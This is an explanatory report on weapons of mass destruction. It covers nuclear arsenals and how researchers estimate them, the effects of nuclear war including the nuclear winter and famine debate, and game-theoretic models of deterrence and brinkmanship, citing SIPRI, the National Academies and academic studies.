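# Preventing nuclear and biological war in the twenty-first century

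## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction, and who has them?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The United States dropped one nuclear weapon on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. An international convention in force since 1975 bans biological weapons, which spread disease or toxins. The danger that a state, or a group within one, will use nuclear or biological weapons did not end with the Cold War, and governments try to contain it with threats of retaliation, treaties, inspections and medical defences.

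The usual definition of "weapons of mass destruction" dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission listed atomic explosives, "radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any weapons developed later with comparable destructive effect (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990). In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, Carus (2012) counted more than 40 definitions with official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five, and found that the US Defense Department had adopted definitions that contradict one another.

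A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) describes biological weapons as bacteria, viruses or toxins together with a means of spreading them to do harm. Chemical weapons are poisons such as chlorine, mustard gas or the nerve agent sarin. The United Nations describes a radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", as one that would scatter radioactive material over a target without a nuclear explosion.

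These weapons differ greatly in how many people they could kill. A poison harms only those who take in a dose, so harming ten times as many people requires roughly ten times as much of it, and wind and rain dilute it. Armies released more than 100,000 tonnes of gas in the First World War, and it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. Radioactive dust has the same limitation. It could make a city district unusable for years, but few people would receive a fatal dose. A single large nuclear warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city, and states have thousands of warheads. A contagious germ multiplies in its victims and travels with them, so the quantity released does not limit the number of deaths. The influenza of 1918, a natural outbreak, killed tens of millions. Anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin can kill a great many of those exposed to the original release, but they do not start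 an epidemic because they do not pass from person to person.

States have also gone further in abolishing chemical weapons than any other category of weapon of mass destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties, and in 2023 its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, finished overseeing the destruction of every declared stockpile. Undeclared weapons are the remaining problem. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a programme that inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016. Investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's has promised to help dismantle what is left. SIPRI also records allegations of use in Sudan and Ukraine. In 2025, inspectors confirmed that a riot control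 agent was present at battlefield sites in Ukraine. The convention forbids using such agents as a method of warfare, and several states asked Russia to explain.

### How nuclear weapons work and how states deliver them

The simplest nuclear weapons use fission alone. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough material is packed closely together, the number of fissions can double about every hundredth of a microsecond. About eighty doublings, which take roughly a millionth of a second, are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. This releases as much energy as exploding roughly 17,000 tonnes of TNT, or 17 kilotons. A weapon's explosive energy is called its yield, and the standard unit is the kiloton. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

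Getting suitable uranium or plutonium is the hard part of building a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want more than 90 per cent, which takes a large enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors, and a state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, has two stages. A fission explosion in the first stage compresses and heats a second stage containing hydrogen isotopes, whose nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy and neutrons that split more uranium. This design yields far more energy for a given weight, so a missile can carry several warheads, each many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, lists yields of 8, 90 or 455 kilotons for the warheads on US submarines and up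 to 800 kilotons for those on some Russian land-based missiles. India and Pakistan demonstrated yields of up to 12 kilotons in their 1998 tests, and there is no public evidence that either has fielded a two-stage weapon. One of North Korea's six tests exceeded 150 kilotons.

Strategic weapons are meant for an adversary's cities, military bases and factories, usually at long range. Non-strategic weapons, also called tactical, are meant for the battlefield, though no definition is generally accepted. A weapon's yield does not determine its category. The American B61-12 bomb can be set to yields from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and Kristensen and Korda count it as strategic when assigned to a B-2 bomber and non-strategic when assigned to an F-35 fighter. The 8-kiloton submarine warhead counts as strategic. China considers all its nuclear weapons strategic, whatever their range.

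The largest nuclear powers can deliver warheads by land, sea and air. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are kept in underground silos or on trucks and can reach another continent in about half an hour. The United States has 400, each now carrying one warhead. Russia has 324, many of which can carry several warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Fourteen American and 13 Russian submarines carry long-range ballistic missiles. Each country also has about 60 bombers, which can drop bombs or release cruise missiles from a distance. Bombers are the only part of the force that commanders can recall after launch. Smaller powers often have fewer options. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and Pakistan is still testing its first sea-based missile.

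States keep these forces chiefly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. So that an enemy cannot avoid nuclear retaliation by striking first, a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to respond with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders.

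### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda sort nuclear warheads by condition, because the world total includes both warheads on submarines at sea and retired ones. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads are in central depots and need some preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading the warhead onto a launcher. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile, the weapons a state could use. Retired warheads have left the stockpile and are waiting to be dismantled. Adding them to the stockpile gives the total inventory.

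| State | First test | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
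| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| **World** | | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** | **2,442** | **12,187** |

*Estimated warheads in January 2026, from Kristensen and Korda. A dash means none, or no figure available.*

Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of all warheads and 83 per cent of the usable ones. They also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads kept on high alert, on ballistic missiles ready for launch at short notice. France and Britain own the rest of those on high alert. "Deployed" is a broader category than "on alert" and includes some 300 American weapons stored at bomber bases and 100 to 120 American bombs at air bases in Europe. China keeps almost all its warheads apart from their missiles. The 34 in the table reflect publicly unconfirmed American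 reports that its submarines may carry nuclear-armed missiles on patrol.

### How researchers count secret weapons

Only the United States, Britain and France have ever published the size of their stockpiles. For the other countries, and increasingly for those three, researchers first count silos, submarines, bombers and truck-mounted launchers using satellite photographs, military parades, budgets and treaty documents. Then they judge how many of these have a nuclear role and how many warheads each carries, and compare the result with leaks and official statements. The second step is less reliable because many missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and photographs rarely show which.

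A state's supply of plutonium and enriched uranium limits how many warheads it can build. SIPRI warns against estimating an arsenal by dividing that supply by the amount needed for one bomb, because states hold some material in reserve and different designs need different amounts. That method has produced estimates of 200 to 400 warheads for Israel. SIPRI estimates about 90, based on leaked intelligence and the number of Israeli aircraft and missiles. North Korea may have material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled about 60.

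About a quarter of the estimated Chinese stockpile depends on one assumption. The US Defense Department puts the stockpile in the low 600s. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, could reach that number from the forces they observed only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. They accepted that assumption and estimated 620 warheads. American forecasts deserve particular caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The current forecast, reported by Cook (2026) in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, is more than 1,000 by 2030. The new silos give this forecast a firmer basis than the earlier ones had, but it appears to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 in a straight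 line.

Official and independent estimates of Russia's forces are closer. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, compared with Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 4,400. The large increase in Russian non-strategic weapons that US officials predicted in 2020 has still not happened, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

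Occasional US disclosures allow a direct test of the method. When the United States first revealed its current stockpile in 2010, it reported 5,113 warheads. Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* noted that the independent estimate was off by 87. The next disclosure was 4,804 for 2013, against an estimate of 4,650, according to Kristensen's *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified*. For September 2023, the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* gives an official number of 3,748 and an estimate of 3,708. Errors of 1 to 3 per cent are impressive, but the United States is the most open of the nine states, so they are little guide to the accuracy of estimates for Pakistan or Israel.

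The same disclosure revealed a much larger error in the estimate of retired American warheads. The researchers had estimated 1,336, but the official count for September 2023 was about 2,000. Their estimate for January 2026 is 1,342, which would be right only if the United States had dismantled about 280 warheads a year since September 2023, roughly four times its pace in 2023. The world total of 12,187 may therefore be several hundred too low, although this would not affect the number of usable weapons.

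*Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a widely cited table from the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), also gives 12,187 in its 2026 update, but it is not an independent check because Kristensen and Korda are lead authors on both counts. The data behind the counts is also getting scarcer. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021 and France stopped in 2026, while the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, removed a source of official data on deployments.

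The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. The total is still falling slowly, from 12,241 in January 2025 to 12,187 a year later, because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they retired earlier. Military stockpiles rose over the same year, from 9,614 to 9,745. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) describes this as the ninth consecutive annual rise in usable warheads.

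Much of the latest change comes from revised estimates. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 warheads added to stockpiles, and Kristensen and Korda attribute most of those to their reassessment of its non-strategic forces. China accounts for 20, and India and North Korea for 10 each. The table also lists 80 retired French warheads for the first time, which are old weapons already withdrawn from submarines. Without the Russian and French revisions, the estimates imply about 40 new warheads in 2025 and some 265 dismantled. Kristensen and Korda think additions may soon outpace dismantlement. That would require a considerably faster build-up, a sharp slowdown in dismantling, or some of both. The American figures for 2023 suggest that dismantling has already slowed.

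No comparable table of biological arsenals exists, because no state admits to having biological weapons and a laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines.

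## What would a nuclear war do to people, climate and food?

A nuclear weapon kills people near the explosion with blast, heat and radiation. It kills others later through fire, fallout and the loss of medical care, clean water and food. A large war might also cool the climate enough to cause famine in countries that were not bombed. Scientists know the immediate effects well from weapon tests and from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The climate effects are much less certain, mainly because researchers disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere.

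### Blast, heat, radiation and fallout

When a nuclear weapon explodes in the air over a city, about half its energy goes into a blast wave and about a third into a flash of heat and light. The flash arrives first and burns exposed skin and ignites paper, fabric and dry wood kilometres away, unless hills, buildings or haze block it. The blast wave follows within seconds and knocks down buildings. It can blow out flames, but it also breaks gas pipes and leaves smouldering rubble that can start larger fires.

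The radius at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, because the energy spreads through a volume. A 300-kiloton weapon has 20 times the yield of a 15-kiloton one, so its blast radius is about 2.7 times as large and the area it destroys about 7.4 times as large. If the smaller weapon flattens ordinary houses out to 1.7 kilometres, an area of 9 square kilometres, the larger one flattens them out to about 4.6 kilometres, an area of 67 square kilometres. Twenty separate 15-kiloton weapons could flatten about 180 square kilometres, which is one reason several small warheads do more damage than a single large one of the same total yield. The reach of the heat grows faster, roughly with the square root of yield in clear air, so large weapons can start fires well beyond the area they flatten.

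The explosion also releases neutrons and gamma rays, mostly within the first minute. Air absorbs this prompt radiation so strongly that it reaches only a little farther from a larger weapon. At Hiroshima, the radiation killed some people who had survived the blast and burns. In a 300-kiloton explosion, almost everyone close enough to receive a fatal dose would die of blast or burns anyway.

Fallout depends on the height of the explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, as it would in most attacks on missile silos, it draws up soil that becomes radioactive and falls back downwind, most of it within a day. An explosion high above a city produces little of this local fallout. Its radioactive residue stays on very small particles that spread around the world and come down over months or years. A 1986 assessment by SCOPE, an international committee of environmental scientists, estimated that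 all the radioactivity from air bursts and about half of that from surface bursts becomes global fallout. As a rule of thumb, radiation from local fallout drops to a tenth after seven hours and a hundredth after two days, so people who stay in a basement or a thick-walled building for the first two days avoid the worst of it.

Many of the injured would need hospitals that no longer had power, staff or supplies. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, also lists mass displacement, infectious disease and malnutrition among the harms that would follow. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at very high altitude could also damage electronics and communications across a continent.

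### From burning cities to famine

Scientists proposed in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". Weapons would ignite targets that contain a lot of fuel, and the fires would turn some of it into soot. Soot that stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, usually washes out in about a week. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so soot there can last for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them and rise further. The soot would dim the sun over much of the world, temperatures and rainfall would drop, harvests would shrink and people would starve. It would also heat the stratosphere, speeding up the destruction of the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

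Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) modelled how soot from six hypothetical nuclear wars could cause famine. They put a chosen quantity of soot for each war into a climate model, used the results to drive crop and fishery models, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year. The five smaller scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The largest is a war with strikes on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and Britain.

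| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons exploded on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food by the end of the second year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

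*Estimates from Xia and colleagues, for a world population of 6.7 billion.*

The greatest cooling in farming regions ranges from 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot to almost 15°C with 150 million. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues found a global average drop of more than 8°C in the largest case (*Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, 2019). Calories from the main crops fall by 7 per cent in the smallest scenario, more than in any year since records began in 1961, and by about 90 per cent in the largest. Northern countries suffer most. With 27 million tonnes of soot, crop and fishery output falls by 30 to 86 per cent in China, Russia, the United States and other northern nuclear powers, but by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan, not counting the destruction there from the war itself.

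The famine figures depend on assumptions about how people would respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stocks in the first year and give half of their livestock grain to people. They also assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could on 1,911 calories a day and give the rest nothing. The calculation does not subtract people killed in the war or allow for farmers switching crops, both of which would lower the toll. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, all of which would raise it.

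The assumption that trade stops accounts for most or all of the famine in the smallest war. In the same models, ending trade with no change in harvests would leave about 5 per cent of people, or some 350 million, without food. The table's figure is lower, at 255 million, because the extra livestock grain offsets some of the loss. The estimate of 5 billion deaths has a different weakness, because it assumes that 4,400 warheads explode on cities, more than the roughly 4,000 that all nine nuclear powers have deployed.

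### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Two American groups studied the same hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over cities, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares their methods. One group, from universities and a civilian research centre, assumed that each bomb would cause a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column that pulls in air from all sides. Their simulation started with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, and 60 to 70 per cent of it reached the stratosphere within weeks. Average surface temperatures in the simulation fell to their lowest in a thousand years.

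The other group worked at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires to work out how high the smoke would rise, instead of assuming a height. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. Cooling was slight and lasted no more than five years. When they instead started the simulation with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they found roughly the same climate effects as the earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about whether the soot would rise that high.

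Robock and colleagues, who belong to the first camp, replied in 2019 that the fires in the Los Alamos simulation were too weak to test the theory. A firestorm needs about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The Los Alamos team used a suburb of Atlanta, which by Robock's calculation had 0.14 grams in the target area and 0.91 across the whole simulated area. They also simulated only 40 minutes of burning, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours. The simulated air was dry, so it left out the heat released when moisture condenses in a rising plume, which according to the National Academies can lift the smoke several kilometres higher.

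Reisner and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) conceded that the Los Alamos team's simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. It argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because collapsed concrete buildings would smoulder instead of burning freely. The team also ran the model with more fuel. With 72 grams per square centimetre, the fires produced about 24 million tonnes of soot, but only 1.5 million tonnes reached the stratosphere during the simulation. This result seriously challenges the idea that the amount of fuel alone determines how much soot reaches the stratosphere, though these runs still left out the heat from condensation.

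Another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, included moisture and got a result between the two. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found no global climate effect if the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. At 16 grams, with a hundred fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

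The answer therefore depends heavily on how much would burn in a modern city, and nobody has good data on that. In 1945, Hiroshima had a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded buildings from the flash and there was less to burn. Wildfire smoke can reach the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight, warms and rises further. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, with an error range almost as large as the estimate. But only about 2 per cent of that smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight most strongly, while some nuclear war simulations have assumed that all the smoke would be black carbon.

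Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible nuclear force has influenced their scientists' judgement. That may be true, but how much fuel there is to burn in cities such as Lahore is a separate question, and the study from Livermore, itself a weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling when there was enough fuel.

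The National Academies reviewed the research without doing their own modelling or choosing between the camps. They concluded that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well, but understand the fires, the ecological effects and human behaviour too poorly to predict the outcome of any particular war. They recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare the results. They also thought many past scenarios were too extreme. Their own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, because they think each side would use about half its arsenal, and they expect military planners to aim mostly at targets outside cities. Using fewer warheads and hitting fewer cities would both reduce the soot. Their review did not cover fallout.

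A United Nations panel is now examining the full range of effects of nuclear war, including radiation. The General Assembly created it in December 2024, and its report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Its 21 members include Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. The panel held a public consultation in New York in April 2026 and scheduled meetings in Geneva for that September. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988.

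### What if the low soot estimates are right?

If the Los Alamos estimates are right, a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred small weapons would not cool the climate enough to cause a global famine. By the figures above, it would still kill about 27 million people directly, and more would die from injuries, disease and hunger in the region. Smoke in the lower atmosphere would pollute the air for weeks. Even with normal harvests, food prices could rise sharply around the world if governments panicked and banned exports.

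The low estimates are less reassuring about a war between the United States and Russia, because Los Alamos simulated a much smaller war. If the usual figure of 150 million tonnes of soot is ten times too high, the remaining 15 million tonnes would still be close to the second scenario in the table, in which more than 900 million people have no food if trade stops. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, tested 12 to 24 million tonnes in a Canadian climate model that had not been used to study nuclear war before. The planet was still 0.2 to 0.6°C cooler, on average, six to fifteen years after the war. Doubling the soot more than tripled this late cooling, because a thicker cloud absorbed more heat and rose higher. With the least soot, the surface briefly warmed in the first summer. The model represents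 the stratosphere crudely, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but they suggest that modest amounts of soot could affect harvests for years.

### Could food stocks and emergency foods prevent a famine?

Food stocks could prevent much of the famine after a small nuclear war. Losing 7 per cent of crops each year for five years adds up to about a third of one year's harvest. World grain stocks are normally about 30 per cent of a year's use, so they could cover most of the gap if the countries holding them, especially China, were willing to share.

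Livestock feed is another large reserve of food. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the American food supply falls by 46 per cent if farmers feed animals as usual, but by less than 1 per cent if half the feed grain goes to people. North Korea's food supply falls by 89 per cent either way, which is why trade matters so much. Xia and colleagues calculated that if the world shared its food evenly, wasted none and gave all its feed grain to people, everyone could eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Governments are unlikely to manage that during a nuclear war, but even partial success could save hundreds of millions of people.

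With 150 million tonnes of soot, giving half the feed grain to people and eliminating household food waste would still leave the world with 71 per cent less food than in 2010. Large-scale survival would then require foods that need little sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen. Xia and colleagues left these foods out of their calculations. They thought such foods could save many lives if they were already in production, but doubted that countries could make all the necessary changes by the second year. Production today is tiny compared with what the world eats, and expanding it would take electricity, machinery and trade after the war had destroyed much of the industry that supplies them.

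## How does nuclear deterrence work, and has it kept the peace?

A nuclear threat deters an attacker who thinks retaliation is likely enough and damaging enough to outweigh the gains from attacking. Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if it does, and the chance of retaliation is p. The expected value of attacking is then (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the threshold is 1/1,001, so a chance of retaliation of about 0.1 per cent is enough to deter the attack.

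Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of p, which may be wrong. A leader who thinks that the other side will be too afraid to retaliate, or that a first strike will destroy its missiles on the ground, may put p close to zero however well the defender has prepared. Leaders also have good reasons to doubt a threat of retaliation. Hitting back does not restore a destroyed city and may bring a second attack, so a victim who thinks only about the future might decide against it.

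The formula also assumes that a leader loses nothing by staying at peace, but some leaders expect to lose their country, their power or their lives if they do not attack. If S is the loss they expect, and a successful attack would avert it, the threshold rises to (G + S)/(G + L). With G at 1, L at 1,000 and S at 500, retaliation must be at least 50 per cent likely to deter. If S is as large as L, even certain retaliation gives the leader no reason to hold back.

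### Forces that can survive an attack

In the 1950s many politicians and strategists thought that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other almost automatically. One American journalist wrote that even ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at the RAND research institute, that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even dispersed and in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack. The chance that any of the ten survived would then be about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the 0.1 per cent that the simple formula requires.

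Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence should be measured by the weapons left after an enemy's first strike, not by the number held before a war. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy its target. A weapon that fails at any wartime stage is useless, so its overall chance of success is found by multiplying the chances at each stage. A 90 per cent chance at each of the five wartime stages gives 59 per cent overall, and 50 per cent at each gives only 3 per cent.

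Popular remedies often failed at one of these stages. The average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and often without bombs or a full load of fuel, though many Americans believed that a third of the country's bombers were always in the air and ready for combat. Spreading bombers over more bases gave limited protection, because each new base cost the United States much more than the extra warhead to destroy it cost the Soviet Union.

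Wohlstetter was too pessimistic about the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But the distinction between striking first and striking second has lasted. It is the main reason the United States, Russia, Britain and France keep missiles on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find.

### Threats that leave something to chance

When both sides have secure retaliatory forces, a threat to start a nuclear war over anything less than national survival is hard to believe, because both sides know that starting one would be suicidal. In 1959 the economist Thomas Schelling, also at RAND, suggested that a nuclear threat could still be credible if it was a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, but it can take steps that might lead to one by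 accident or loss of control, such as putting forces on alert or sending troops into a disputed area. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, recommends the idea as a way to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

A crisis of this kind, often called brinkmanship, is a contest in taking risks. A state that would gain V by prevailing and lose L in a nuclear war should accept a risk of war of up to V/(V + L), the same formula as for the attacker. If the gain is 1 per cent of the loss, the most it should accept is about 1 per cent. Each side raises the risk until one reaches its limit and gives way. Neither knows the other's limit, and war could break out at any step before then.

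In the standard version of this theory, the balance of conventional forces makes almost no difference. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) gives it a role, using a model in which a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force improves the challenger's chances if the fighting stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely. The defender then decides whether to resist, and resisting adds to the risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more resolute than the challenger.

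The model also shows why a weak state might want nuclear weapons. A strong neighbour can answer any provocation from a non-nuclear state with its whole army. If the weak state has nuclear weapons, a large counter-attack could end in nuclear war, so the outcome depends less on military strength and more on which side is willing to run the greater risk. Powell thought this described Pakistan's position in the dispute with India over Kashmir.

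Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reached a different conclusion by assuming that the danger grows as the fighting goes on, because a longer war gives more time for false alarms, misread maps and attacks on command systems. In Schram's model, a conventional war ends at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where p is now the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace, while nuclear war breaks out at a constant rate n. Evenly matched wars last longest, so they are the most likely to turn nuclear. If α is 1 and n is 0.1, the chance that the war turns nuclear is 2.4 per cent when p is 0.5 and 0.9 per cent when p is 0.9.

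Fear of nuclear war can therefore make a state attack harder, to end the fighting quickly. Schram cites the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019, neither of which looks like the restraint that Powell's model predicts. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the daily nuclear risk stays the same however violent the fighting is. A rapid, overwhelming attack might frighten the other side into using nuclear weapons sooner, a possibility Schram leaves to later research.

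### Protecting allies

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to protect an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This promise is harder to make credible than a promise to defend one's own territory. The protector usually values an ally's survival less than its own, so V is smaller and the protector should accept less risk. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

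The United States stationed troops in West Germany partly as a "tripwire". They might have been too few to stop a Soviet invasion, but many of them would have died in one, which would have made it much harder for a president to stay out of the war. Schelling thought a limited war in Europe would matter mainly by raising the risk of a larger one.

Schram's model suggests that nuclear risk cannot simply replace conventional forces. The risk makes an attack more dangerous for the challenger, but it also makes resistance more dangerous for the defender, who may need a stronger army to be willing to fight. That would help explain why NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent so heavily on conventional forces when both had nuclear weapons, and why the Eisenhower administration found it hard to substitute nuclear weapons for conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce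 a nuclear-armed opponent in a crisis if, among other things, it has a conventional option that would achieve something useful without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that safety from nuclear war could make smaller wars more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will use nuclear weapons, they can fight with conventional ones at less risk. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports Snyder's argument with a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons.

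Powell's explanation of small wars is nearly the opposite. In his model, a greater danger of nuclear escalation makes large conventional attacks less likely and small ones more likely, because the stronger side dares not retaliate with full force. Both explanations predict small wars between nuclear-armed states, but they have different consequences for policy. A safer nuclear balance would mean more conventional fighting if Snyder was right, but could reduce small provocations if Powell was right, because the stronger side could punish them. Robert Jervis, another leading theorist, doubted that the paradox would have much effect in practice, since a challenger could never be sure that the fighting would stay under control.

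### Do nuclear-armed states fight each other less?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a war with each other, but that does not show what would have happened without nuclear weapons. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing many pairs of states. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) covered every pair in the world, grouped by whether both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more disputes and more wars. When both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war were much lower, but the states took more risks in minor disputes. Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability-instability paradox.

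*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reanalysed data that had earlier been used to imply that pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than ordinary pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) attributed that figure to a computational error. No historical record could support such a number. If ordinary pairs fought once in every 1,000 years of coexistence, nuclear pairs would fight once in 2.7 billion years. One later dataset, covering 1954 to 2010, contains 44 nuclear pairs with a combined 1,115 years of observation. Even if none of those pairs had ever fought, the true rate could still be as high as about one war in every 370 years of coexistence.

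Using what they considered better methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs of states. These pairs were also not significantly more likely to have minor clashes, once the analysis accounted for how often they had fought before getting nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states often have other reasons not to fight. Many are far apart, and a war between great powers would be very destructive even without nuclear weapons.

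"Not significantly less likely" means only that the estimated effect could not be distinguished from zero. With so few nuclear pairs, the study could have missed even a large effect. Bell and Miller accept that nuclear weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. They also found more minor conflict in pairs with only one nuclear-armed state, and thought this was because states with new nuclear weapons expand their interests and quarrel with countries they had not fought before. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, which accounts for more differences between pairs, finds that this increase is not robust. Its more reliable result is that other states are less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state.

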